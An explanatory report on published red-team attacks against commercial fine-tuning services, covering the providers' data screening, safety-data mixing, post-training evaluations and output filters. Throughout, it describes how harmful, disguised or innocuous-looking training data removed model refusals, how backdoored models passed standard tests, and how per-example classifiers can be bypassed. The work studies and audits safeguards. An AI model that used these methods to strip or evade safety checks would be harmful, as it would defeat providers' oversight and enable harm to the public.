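# Published attacks on commercial fine-tuning services as external audits of their safeguards

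## What is a hosted fine-tuning service, and where can its provider place safeguards?

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a small set of examples, so that it does one kind of work better or answers in a particular style. In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the company that runs the service (the provider) trains a private version of a model on them. The customer pays to use this version but does not receive its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have run such services.

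Since 2023, researchers at universities, nonprofits and one government institute have used these services as customers, uploaded training data that might remove a model's safeguards, and published the results. Providers disclose little about their checks, so the published attacks are a main public source of information on which checks existed and whether they worked.

### What the training does

The customer's file is a list of short conversations, each with a user's message and the answer the customer wants the model to give. Most also begin with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions such as to be polite and brief. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. When OpenAI launched the service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it priced training three times on a file of 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) at $2.40.

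The provider then adjusts the weights until the model becomes more likely to produce the customer's answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples, and $s_i$, $u_i$ and $a_i$ are the system prompt, user message and desired answer in example $i$. The original weights are $\theta$, training changes them by $\Delta\theta$, and $p$ is the probability that the changed model gives exactly the desired answer to that prompt and message. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is 0 for an answer with probability 1, about 0.7 for probability 0.5, and about 4.6 for probability 0.01. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each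 computed from a batch of examples, to make the total penalty as small as possible.

The formula counts only the answers in the customer's file. It has no term for safety or for anything else the model could do before fine-tuning. If a change to the weights makes the customer's answers more likely but also weakens a refusal elsewhere, the formula doesn't penalize the weaker refusal.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals because the model learned them through training. Developers teach a model to decline harmful requests by showing it example answers (instruction tuning) and by rewarding the answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Fine-tuning on a customer's data changes the same weights that store this behaviour. Qi and colleagues suggest two ways in which even harmless data could weaken it. The model could lose old behaviour while learning something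 new, as neural networks tend to do (catastrophic forgetting). Training for helpfulness could also conflict with harmlessness, since examples in which the model always complies could teach it to comply with harmful requests too.

Openly harmful data consists of examples that any reader would recognise as harmful requests with compliant answers. Fine-tuning on it directly trains the model to comply with such requests. Very few examples may be enough (ten were for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023), because the model generalises from them to requests that are not in the file. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training changes a model only superficially. That interpretation is plausible, but their tests compared answers and did not examine the weights.

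After training, the customer gets an endpoint, an address where it can query the new model as much as it likes without having access to the weights. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, has argued in a policy brief that closed models with this kind of fine-tuning access are much closer in risk to open models, whose weights anybody can download. This seems right as a description of what an attacker may end up with. But the provider has a large advantage over the developer of an open model because training and all later use run on the provider's own computers, where it can watch and intervene.

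### When the services opened

Google let customers tune PaLM 2 in preview from 10 May 2023. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22 August, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023), and Google Cloud made tuning of the text version of PaLM 2 generally available on 29 August. GPT-4 fine-tuning followed that autumn under tighter conditions. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), posted on 6 November, described an experimental programme to which developers already active in GPT-3.5 fine-tuning would be able to apply.

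The other models that testers have attacked became tunable the next year. On Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, tuning became available for Gemini 1.0 Pro on 9 April 2024 and generally available for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash on 24 September, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku became tunable on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosted models, on 10 July. According to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), customers at first had to request access; general availability came on 1 November. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. The provider (Amazon) and the developer (Anthropic) are therefore different companies, and an outsider cannot easily tell which of them designed a given safeguard. OpenAI opened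 GPT-4o fine-tuning to developers on every paid tier on 20 August 2024 and has been winding down its fine-tuning platform since May 2026.

### Five points at which a provider can intervene

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei et al., 2024) lists four defences: screening the uploaded data, mixing in safety examples, testing the finished model, and filtering its inputs and outputs. Before any of these, a provider can also choose who may train a model.

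At the access stage, the provider can check an applicant's account and history. It has not yet seen any training data, and an attacker with a clean record looks like any other developer. Restricting access also limits who can test the service. Halawi and colleagues got early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning because OpenAI admitted them to its external red-teaming, in which a company invites outsiders to attack a system and report its faults. An outside customer learns whether its own application for access succeeded, but much less about how the provider decides.

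Training-data screening automatically checks the uploaded examples and can refuse the whole job. At the GPT-3.5 Turbo launch, OpenAI announced that all training data would pass through its Moderation API (a classifier for harmful text) and a second system built on GPT-4. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness. If the system detects harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. The list has no separate category for fraud or malware. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that OpenAI and Bedrock screened training data and that Google's Vertex AI did not.

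The provider can read every example at this point, which makes screening the natural defence against openly harmful data. How much it catches depends on the classifier. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that three off-the-shelf tools missed most of a set of openly harmful examples, all of which GPT-4 caught when used as a judge. Disguised harmful data is harder to catch because each example looks innocuous and the harm comes from the combination. A content classifier can't detect harmless data that happens to weaken refusals, because there is no harmful content to flag. Screening also requires the provider to inspect customers' files, which raises concerns about privacy and trade secrets. The customer sees whether the provider accepted the job and perhaps a category label, but not the score or how close the file came to the threshold.

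During training, the provider can add its own examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the sum in the formula above includes terms that favor refusing. This method doesn't detect misuse, and it works the same way whether the customer is careless or malicious. However, it only partly preserves the model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues added safety examples to openly harmful data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of harmful test requests that the model answered fell from 91.8% to as low as 23.0%, compared with 1.8% before any fine-tuning. They attribute the remaining gap to the difference between the original safety training, which used human feedback, and the added training, which used only example answers.

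This safeguard is the hardest for outsiders to observe. A provider can mix in safety data without telling anyone, and the customer gets a model that refuses somewhat more than its file would suggest. In its announcement for Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic says its fine-tuning technique preserves the model family's low risk of harmful outputs, but it gives no detail, so this could refer to added safety data or to something else.

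After training, the provider can run a post-training safety evaluation, which tests the new model on harmful requests before the customer may use it. OpenAI's guide, as it stood in mid-2026, lists 13 categories, including threatening harassment, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that misses any of them and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and withholds it if the rate of harmful answers is too high. It logs only whether the model is deployable, so the log doesn't show how narrowly a model passed.

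An evaluation of this kind measures behaviour directly, so it can catch damage from any training data, including harmless data, but it covers only the requests on the evaluator's list. A model may refuse all of those and still comply under some condition the evaluator never tries. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and Qi and colleagues built one in 2023 to show that a standard test would miss it.

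A more thorough check helps only partly. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads samples of the training data and questions the model both before and after training. Across eight published attacks and a set of benign fine-tunes, it caught 56.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the benign models. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, an agent with these rates would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 honest customers. Halawi and colleagues ask that a defence have both high recall (it catches most misuse) and high precision (most of what it flags is misuse), but high precision is hard to achieve when attackers are rare.

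Customers see whether their model passes the evaluation, and they sometimes notice when the evaluation itself changes. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that the same dataset, settings and random seed that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one. A reply attributed this to something on OpenAI's side that an update had since fixed. One anecdote proves little about the cause, but it suggests that a published test describes the service as it was on the days of the test.

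The provider's last opportunity to place safeguards comes while the customer uses the model. An output filter is a classifier that checks requests and answers as they pass, and account monitoring looks for patterns of abuse over a longer period. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) mentions continuous automated safety tests of fine-tuned models and usage monitoring. ITPro's *Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opens door for company-specific models, GPT-4 level performance* reported that OpenAI kept data from the service for up to 30 days to check for abuse.

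Once the fine-tuned model is in use, the provider can see what the customer wants from it, which no earlier check reveals. A filter can still miss harm that its classifier doesn't recognise, and it leaves the model itself as compromised as before. A customer notices when a filter cuts off an answer, though the block can be hard to tell from a refusal by the model. Customers can't see monitoring unless it leads to a warning or suspension. If researchers testing the service receive neither, the provider may have missed the test, or may have noticed it and chosen to let it run.

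### How testers measure the damage

Nearly all the studies report some version of a harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A tester needs a fixed list of requests and a judge to score the answers. Qi and colleagues collected 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and adapted some of them from existing red-teaming prompts. Because human judges are slow and expensive, Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the answers. It received the policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and returned a mark from 1 to 5. They also compared its marks with those of human raters. Their rate counts only answers with the top mark of 5.

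Murphy and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a public test with 60 requests in six categories, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge determines whether the model refused, then grades how specific and how convincing the answer is. The resulting score, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible), combines willingness with quality. An average of 0.5 could come from a model that answers every request half-usefully, or from one that answers half of them perfectly and refuses the rest. These scores therefore shouldn't be ranked alongside harmful-answer rates. Neither measures how much harm an answer could do in the world, a limit that Qi and colleagues acknowledge for their own test.

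The rate at which a fine-tuned model answers harmful requests means little without the same measurement from before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in both runs and turned off randomness in the model's answers, so that any difference would come from the training alone. The choice of requests still introduces chance. If a model answers 30% of them, the usual 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way with 330 requests and about 12 with 60. The training run also adds variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tests whether the safety scores of 150 fine-tuned versions of two models repeat when only incidental details change, such as the random seed. These sources of variation could explain a difference of a few points between two services that were each tested once, but not a jump from 2% to 90%.

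A researcher who uploads harmful training data as an ordinary customer learns whether the service refuses the job, at which stage, and how the fine-tuned model behaves if the service releases it. Providers seldom publish this information. When the researcher publishes the results with a date and a harmful-answer rate, they give outside evidence about the provider's safeguards, so the attack is in effect an external audit, even though nobody commissioned it as one.

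## What did the first tests find in 2023?

Three groups of researchers attacked OpenAI's fine-tuning service in the last months of 2023, and each produced a model that answered most of the harmful requests in its test. Qi and colleagues published their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo in October. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) followed in November with results for GPT-4 in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In December, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) reported the results of submitting data for both models in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. These results describe the service only as it stood in those months, and OpenAI changed its checks while the papers were still coming out.

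### Openly harmful data on GPT-3.5 Turbo

When OpenAI opened the service in August 2023, it said it screened training data "to preserve the default model's safety features through the fine-tuning process". Two months later, Qi and colleagues published a direct test of that aim. They submitted sets of 10, 50 and 100 openly harmful examples, after checking by hand that each was harmful and making sure that none overlapped with their 330 test requests.

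Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with 6 of the 330 test requests (1.8%). After training on 10 examples, it complied with 293 (88.8%). Larger training sets made little difference, with rates of 87.0% for 50 examples and 91.8% for 100. OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for training on the 10 examples.

As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, none of this triggered OpenAI's screening or any other safeguard. That is surprising, because OpenAI had named its Moderation API as one of the two parts of the screening. When the researchers ran the 100 harmful examples through the public version of that API, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. They suggest that OpenAI may have set the version in its fine-tuning service to flag much less.

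The fine-tuned model also kept most of its ability. On MT-Bench, a test of general skill graded from 1 to 10, the original model scored 8.00 and the one trained on 100 harmful examples scored 7.46. An attacker therefore got a model that rarely refused and was nearly as capable as the one OpenAI sold. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a smaller model from Meta with downloadable weights, on the same data. Its harmful-answer rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and to about 80% with 50 or 100, so on this test the closed model was no more resistant than the open one.

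They also produced a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo that would have passed a standard safety test. It normally gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the requests, but it answered 63.3% of the same requests under a condition such a test wouldn't include.

The reliability of these rates depends on GPT-4, which judged the answers. Qi and colleagues checked its scores against 400 answers that four of them had marked themselves. On the full scale from 1 to 5, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.539 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.792 when they reduced the marks to harmful or not harmful. But the published rates count only answers that scored 5, so they depend on the finer scale, where people and GPT-4 agreed less. The human marks also weren't fully independent of GPT-4. In a preparatory round, the four raters met to settle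 seven disagreements, and GPT-4's written reasoning helped them settle three.

These are reasons to distrust the last few percentage points. They can't turn 6 requests into 293.

Qi and colleagues withheld the 330 requests, which makes their result hard to check. Some of the requests had led the fine-tuned models to give what looked like real links to malicious websites. As a substitute, they published results on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, and judged the responses by searching for refusal phrases. After the model was trained on 100 harmful examples, the share of its responses without a refusal phrase rose from 0.4% to 85.0%. This was nearly the same as the result on the withheld requests, even though the judge was much cruder.

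### The same kind of data on GPT-4

In 2023, Zhan and colleagues tested whether a more capable model would be harder to corrupt. They trained GPT-4 on 340 harmful requests paired with compliant answers from a weaker open model, and the fine-tuning service accepted the data. After training, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 56 of 59 test requests (94.9%), up from 4 (6.8%) before.

With so few requests, the second figure is imprecise (a 95% interval runs from roughly 86% to 98%), but the change is clearly large. The untuned model had already answered 4 of the requests, which asked for an article promoting gambling, tax advice, and emails advertising a multi-level marketing scheme and payday loans. Zhan and colleagues concede that all but the tax question are ambiguous violations of OpenAI's terms. If all four are excluded, the untuned model answered none of the remaining 55 requests and the fine-tuned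 one answered at least 52.

Zhan and colleagues used a looser standard for harmful answers than Qi and colleagues did. One author labelled all the answers and counted an answer as harmful even if it also tried to talk the user out of the plan. Qi and colleagues would probably have scored some of those answers below 5. This difference matters most for a further experiment, in which Zhan and colleagues cut the training set to about a tenth of its size. Training on roughly 30 examples still brought the rate of harmful answers close to 100%, but more of the answers were only partly harmful.

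A more serious weakness is that the test closely resembled the training data. Zhan and colleagues combined 78 requests of their own with the 520 from AdvBench, held back 59 at random for the test, and built the training set from the rest. The test therefore measures how well the training carries over to requests of the same kind. To test other kinds, they wrote 16 harder requests on subjects such as theft, suicide and malware. The fine-tuned model answered 10 of these immediately and the other 6 only after further conversation, while the untuned GPT-4 continued to refuse them. The rate of immediate answers, 10 out of 16, is still high but well below the 94.9% on the held-out test, and it is probably closer to what an attacker with an unusual request would have achieved.

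Like GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 kept its general ability after the training. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%, compared with 69.0% for the untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Qi and colleagues' cost of $0.20 and Zhan and colleagues' cost of under $245 cover different expenses, though neither sum would have deterred anyone with a serious purpose. The $0.20 covers only OpenAI's fee for training on 10 examples. The $245 includes an estimated $180 for writing the requests, generating the answers and removing the harmless ones. The remaining $63 is a guess at the training fee. OpenAI had no public price for GPT-4 fine-tuning, so Zhan and colleagues assumed that it would cost 30 times as much as for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 340 examples would have cost $2.10.

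After Zhan and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI, the company added some filters. When the researchers ran their method again, the service blocked certain harmful requests but still accepted their training examples.

A month later, the finding that GPT-4 fine-tuning accepts openly harmful data no longer held. When Pelrine and colleagues of the research nonprofit FAR AI submitted openly harmful datasets for both models, OpenAI's service refused them for GPT-4 but accepted them for GPT-3.5. They also report that it blocked Zhan and colleagues' data for GPT-4. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had tightened its screening for GPT-4 in the meantime, although an outsider can't rule out others, such as different treatment of different accounts.

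### Harmless data

A provider can look for harmful examples in the data an attacker uploads, but Qi and colleagues also considered customers with no bad intentions. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one pass through the data, the harmful-answer rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca (from 18 requests to 105) and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly.

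That is a much smaller increase than openly harmful data causes, but it is far too large to be chance. The rate also rose with Llama-2, from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. Qi and colleagues describe a customer who fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high-school students and trusts the original safety training to hold. This customer would have seen nothing in the fine-tuning process to show that the chatbot had become several times more likely to help with a harmful request.

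In both models and with every harmless dataset, refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered these subjects less thoroughly, though they add that the cause could be the models' pre-training data. A customer who tested only for hate speech or violence might have concluded that the model was still safe.

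More training didn't raise the rate. With Alpaca, it fell from 31.8% after one pass to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues think the model was overfitting, that is, fitting the training examples so closely that it became worse at answering other requests, including harmful ones, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model became safer. After one pass, the Alpaca model already scored only 6.68 on MT-Bench, a larger loss of ability than the 100 harmful examples had caused.

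Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the share of harmful requests that the Alpaca model answered from 31.8% to about 20%, but adding more of them stopped helping after a point. In the experiment with openly harmful data, the same remedy had left a rate of 23.0%. It therefore undid about three quarters of the damage from harmful data but less than half of the damage from harmless data.

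Pelrine and colleagues found that harmless data could weaken GPT-4's refusals much more than this. The service accepted their harmless sets, and training on one of them raised the harmful-answer rate from 0.8% to 71.2%. Training on another harmless set alone left the rate at 1.3%. The effect of harmless data therefore varies widely and is hard to predict from reading the examples. Qi and colleagues had already warned that an attacker could search for the harmless data that does the most damage.

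Later work on open models has confirmed the effect but not its size. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lost a substantial part of their safety after standard fine-tuning on school-level maths problems, although less than after fine-tuning on harmful data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found only a modest loss from ordinary harmless datasets in experiments with small Llama and Qwen models. They also noticed that some of these datasets contain examples that moderation tools flag. Some of the damage that researchers have attributed to harmless data may therefore come from a few examples that aren't harmless. This is unlikely to explain all of the damage, since maths problems contain very little to flag.

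Researchers also disagree about why fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work. A few unusual examples may pull the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety, or the training settings may be too aggressive, as Qi and colleagues had seen with Llama-2. Another possible cause is the loss landscape, meaning the way the training penalty rises and falls as the weights change. The paper itself proposes that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. Providers could in principle learn to screen for a few unusual examples, but if the problem lies in how the model stores its refusals, they would have to change the training or test the finished model.

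### Email addresses

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to withhold personal details they may have seen in their original training. Fine-tuning can undo both. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection that the model had probably seen in its original training. They then asked the fine-tuned model for other people's addresses from the same collection. It answered every question, and 69.9% of the addresses were correct.

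Fine-tuning seems to have brought back information from GPT-3.5's training data that the model wouldn't otherwise have revealed. Addresses at one company tend to follow a pattern that a model could pick up from ten examples, but two of the comparisons suggest that GPT-3.5 wasn't just guessing. When Chen and colleagues put example pairs into the untuned model's prompt, together with a known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), it produced plenty of addresses but none were correct. They also trained Llama-2 on 100 pairs through Microsoft's Azure service, and it got none right either. Llama-2 probably had nothing to recall, because Meta had tried to keep sources rich in personal information out of its training data. It is also a much smaller model, which weakens the comparison a little.

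OpenAI's service didn't stop any of this for GPT-3.5, but Pelrine and colleagues report that for GPT-4 it blocked the email data that had worked on GPT-3.5. That data was a list of names and addresses, with nothing violent or obscene in it, so the screening for GPT-4 must have looked for more than offensive text. In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues also confirm that GPT-4 fine-tuning had a moderation system, and add that other researchers had already found a way round it.

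Pelrine and colleagues also ran their own email test, in which 10 of 20 addresses were correct. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Even the low end would be a serious leak, so blocking one set of email data hadn't solved the problem.

### How the wording of the questions changed the rates

In their main test of harmful requests, Pelrine and colleagues added fixed wording to each question. They also published the same models' results without this wording, and the differences are large.

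| Model | Harmful-answer rate with the added wording | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| One of the fine-tuned models | 80.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 after training on a harmless set | 71.2% | 37.3% |
| GPT-3.5 without any fine-tuning | 63.7% | 12.7% |

The wording alone made the untuned GPT-3.5 answer five times as many harmful requests. Someone who saw a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 score 64% on this test might blame the fine-tuning, but the untuned model scores the same. The model at the top of the table looks almost completely compromised or almost perfectly safe, depending on the wording. A provider that tested it with plain questions would have measured 3.5% and might well have approved it.

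The higher rate is the fairer estimate of what an attacker gets, because an attacker can word a question however they like. For a customer whose model has lost some of its refusals by accident, the rate on plain questions is more relevant, because those are closer to what ordinary users would type. For harmless data, that rate is 37.3% rather than 71.2%, which is still far above the 0.8% that Pelrine and colleagues report for GPT-4 before fine-tuning.

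Comparisons between papers are less reliable. All three groups used requests from AdvBench and measured GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning it, but their results differed. Qi and colleagues found that the model answered less than 1% of AdvBench requests. Zhan and colleagues, whose test came mostly from the same list, found 6.8%. Pelrine and colleagues found 12.7% or 63.7%, depending on the wording. The groups used different judges and instructions to the model, and perhaps different versions of it. Even within Qi and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning answered 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% of one set of 330 requests, depending only on the system prompt.

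The reliable comparisons are therefore those within a single paper, with the same questions, wording and judge before and after training. Comparing 88.8%, 94.9% and 71.2% does not show that GPT-4 was more fragile than GPT-3.5, or that harmless data is nearly as dangerous as harmful data.

In December 2023, OpenAI refused openly harmful datasets for one of its models but accepted them for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which far more people could fine-tune and for which OpenAI had publicly described its checks. This is the firmest evidence in these papers, because whether OpenAI accepted a file doesn't depend on any judge or wording. OpenAI may have had a sensible reason to screen the other model more strictly, since a more capable model can do more harm. But nobody could have learned of the difference from OpenAI's August announcement. Outsiders found it by submitting the same kind of data for both models.

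Harmless data was accepted for both models, and stricter content screening would have changed little, because a provider can't refuse everyday instructions without turning away ordinary customers. To catch the damage from such data, the provider would have had to test each model after training, and no such test stopped the models that Qi and colleagues trained in 2023.

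## Did the safeguards catch harmful data that was disguised?

After OpenAI began refusing openly harmful data, researchers turned to data containing little or nothing that a content check would flag. Some disguised harmful examples, and others used harmless examples that weaken a model's refusals. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 got such data through OpenAI's service, and one also got it through Amazon Bedrock. It is less clear which safeguards failed, because some of the models never faced a post-training safety evaluation and most of the output filters were the researchers' own stand-ins.

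### Training-data screening

Halawi and colleagues ran the clearest test of screening in 2024, when they submitted the same kind of harmful examples for GPT-4 both in plain form and disguised so that the classifier could not recognise the content. OpenAI's screening flagged 99% of the plain data and the service rejected the job, but it accepted the disguised data. Since the screening could catch this material in plain form, the disguise alone explains why it got through.

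After training, GPT-4 complied with 99.4% of 520 harmful requests when the researchers disguised them the same way. The original GPT-4 had complied with 0.6%. When the researchers left the disguised harmful examples out of the training data, the rate was 25.8%, so the examples that the screening missed accounted for most of the increase. The trained model was less capable when working with disguised text, but it still did better than Llama 2 70B, then a leading open model, on a multiple-choice test of 1,172 questions.

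GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't learn the disguise and scored close to chance on the same test. Of these two models, then, the more capable one was more vulnerable. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports a related trend in 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. When a small share of the training data was harmful, larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite. Those models didn't have to learn a disguise, so the result supports a general link between capability and vulnerability better than it supports a link specific to disguised data.

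More capable models also help the defender. GPT-4 couldn't work out what the disguised examples meant, even with 25 of them to study, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could.

Moderation tools can even flag disguised data less often than ordinary data. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran several datasets through OpenAI's public Moderation API. It flagged 90% of an openly harmful set, 10% of a widely used set of ordinary helpful answers, and none of a set they had disguised using Halawi and colleagues' method.

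Kazdan and colleagues made their data by altering the ordinary set to weaken refusals without adding anything harmful. OpenAI's public classifier flagged 10.2% of the altered examples, compared with 9.8% of the originals. OpenAI accepted the altered data for GPT-4o and Bedrock accepted it for Claude 3 Haiku, but OpenAI blocked an openly harmful set. OpenAI's screening must therefore either allow some flagged examples or use a different classifier.

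According to OpenAI's guide, as quoted by Davies and colleagues, the service rejects a file that "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", which suggests that it accepts some. Bowen and colleagues think this tolerance is why small amounts of harmful data get through. The service refused only one of the 30 jobs they submitted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at upload. They suspect that a stricter threshold would turn away too many honest customers.

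Training data can also do harm without containing anything that a filter for violence or abuse is designed to detect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues, who were studying misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users want), fine-tuned several models on programming examples in which the assistant's code had security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, the models wrote insecure code but also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

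Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment. The second result is a problem for screening, because a classifier that reads only the code can't tell the educational dataset from the insecure code that did cause it.

OpenAI's service was still accepting the insecure code in 2026. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used it to train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o graded how well aligned the answers were. The grades fell for all four models. They don't measure compliance with harmful requests, so they aren't comparable with harmful-answer rates. It is debatable whether OpenAI should have refused the data, since many honest customers presumably upload flawed code without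 knowing it.

### Why checking one example at a time falls short

Screening might seem to need only a better classifier. Davies and colleagues argue that no classifier will be good enough as long as it judges each example separately. Such a check amounts to a rule for rejecting a file of $m$ examples when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[s(x_i) > t\right] > k$$

Here $s(x_i)$ is the suspicion score the classifier gives to example $x_i$, and $t$ is the score above which it flags an example. The bracket equals 1 for a flagged example and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of flagged examples the provider tolerates. The provider can improve the scores, lower $t$ or lower $k$.

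Suppose an honest customer could have uploaded any one of the examples in an attacker's file. A rule strict enough to reject this file will also reject honest files with similar examples. The harm lies in a pattern across the examples, and the sum does not compare examples with one another. The same reasoning applies to an output filter that judges each exchange separately.

This argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the provider allows some requests that contain harmful text, as long as the task itself is harmless. The second is that a model has several ordinary ways of answering such a request, which stay the same from one request to the next. Both seem realistic. OpenAI's published rules for its models allowed such requests in 2024, for tasks such as translating or classifying a text, and a provider that banned them would have to turn away customers such as content moderators.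 The second assumption is true of nearly any language model.

To test the argument, Davies and colleagues built two datasets in which each example was harmless and ordinary on its own. OpenAI's service accepted both for fine-tuning GPT-4o. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models 61 four-option multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives and 39 about copyright infringement. Both models answered 60 of the explosives questions and all 39 copyright questions correctly. With so few questions, the true accuracy on either subject could be as low as about 91%, but guessing would give only 25%.

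Stricter rules for training data wouldn't have solved the problem. In another test, Davies and colleagues removed all harmful text from the training data and used it only in the questions they asked afterwards. Accuracy then ranged from 69% to 98%.

These results are better evidence about the checks than about practical danger. Picking one of four options conveys two bits of information, and the person asking has to supply the options. The researchers also trained the model on similar questions they already had answers to. They outline a way to get free text out of such a model but didn't test it, and they say their attack is not the most practical one.

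The argument also covers only checks that assess each example separately. A provider could instead compare examples across a whole file. Davies and colleagues looked at this only briefly, and showed that an attacker can make a pattern across examples harder to find.

### Post-training safety evaluation

A test of the finished model can catch this kind of attack only if it includes disguised requests. Halawi and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4 refused all 520 harmful requests in plain English, so a standard test would have rated it slightly safer than the original model. Adding safety examples during training wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a model can learn to refuse plain requests while complying with disguised ones.

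In 2024 this was a prediction about such tests, since OpenAI doesn't appear to have evaluated fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 at all. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) later repeated two versions of the method on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's live fine-tuning service, and the service's safeguards stopped neither.

Bowen and colleagues ran 30 fine-tuning jobs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in 2024. OpenAI evaluated the models after training, blocking 14 and releasing 15. Most of the training files consisted largely of passages from books, to which the researchers added small amounts of other material.

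| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Book passages only | Both blocked after training | One blocked after training, one released |
| Book passages and some openly harmful answers | All four blocked after training | All four blocked after training |
| Book passages and some biased political commentary | Three blocked after training, one refused at upload | All four released |
| Secure code only | Released | Released |
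| Code, some of it with security holes | All four released | All four released |

Bowen and colleagues conclude that the evaluation was quite effective against the openly harmful answers. This is hard to judge for GPT-4o mini, because OpenAI also blocked the model when the file contained only book passages. The GPT-4o results are better evidence, because OpenAI blocked all four models trained on openly harmful answers and released five of the other six trained on book passages.

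It is puzzling that OpenAI released the GPT-4o model, which had learned a nearly maximal political bias from the commentary, but blocked the smaller model. Releasing the models trained on code was mostly reasonable, since few of them learned the bad habit.

Bowen and colleagues then lightly disguised the openly harmful answers, and this version got past both the screening and the evaluation on GPT-4o. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o refused 94% of the harmful requests when asked in a matching form, compared with 4% afterwards. The test had only 50 requests, but the drop is far too large for the small sample to explain it. One researcher had the idea in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon. Members of the same group later used related methods to test three providers.

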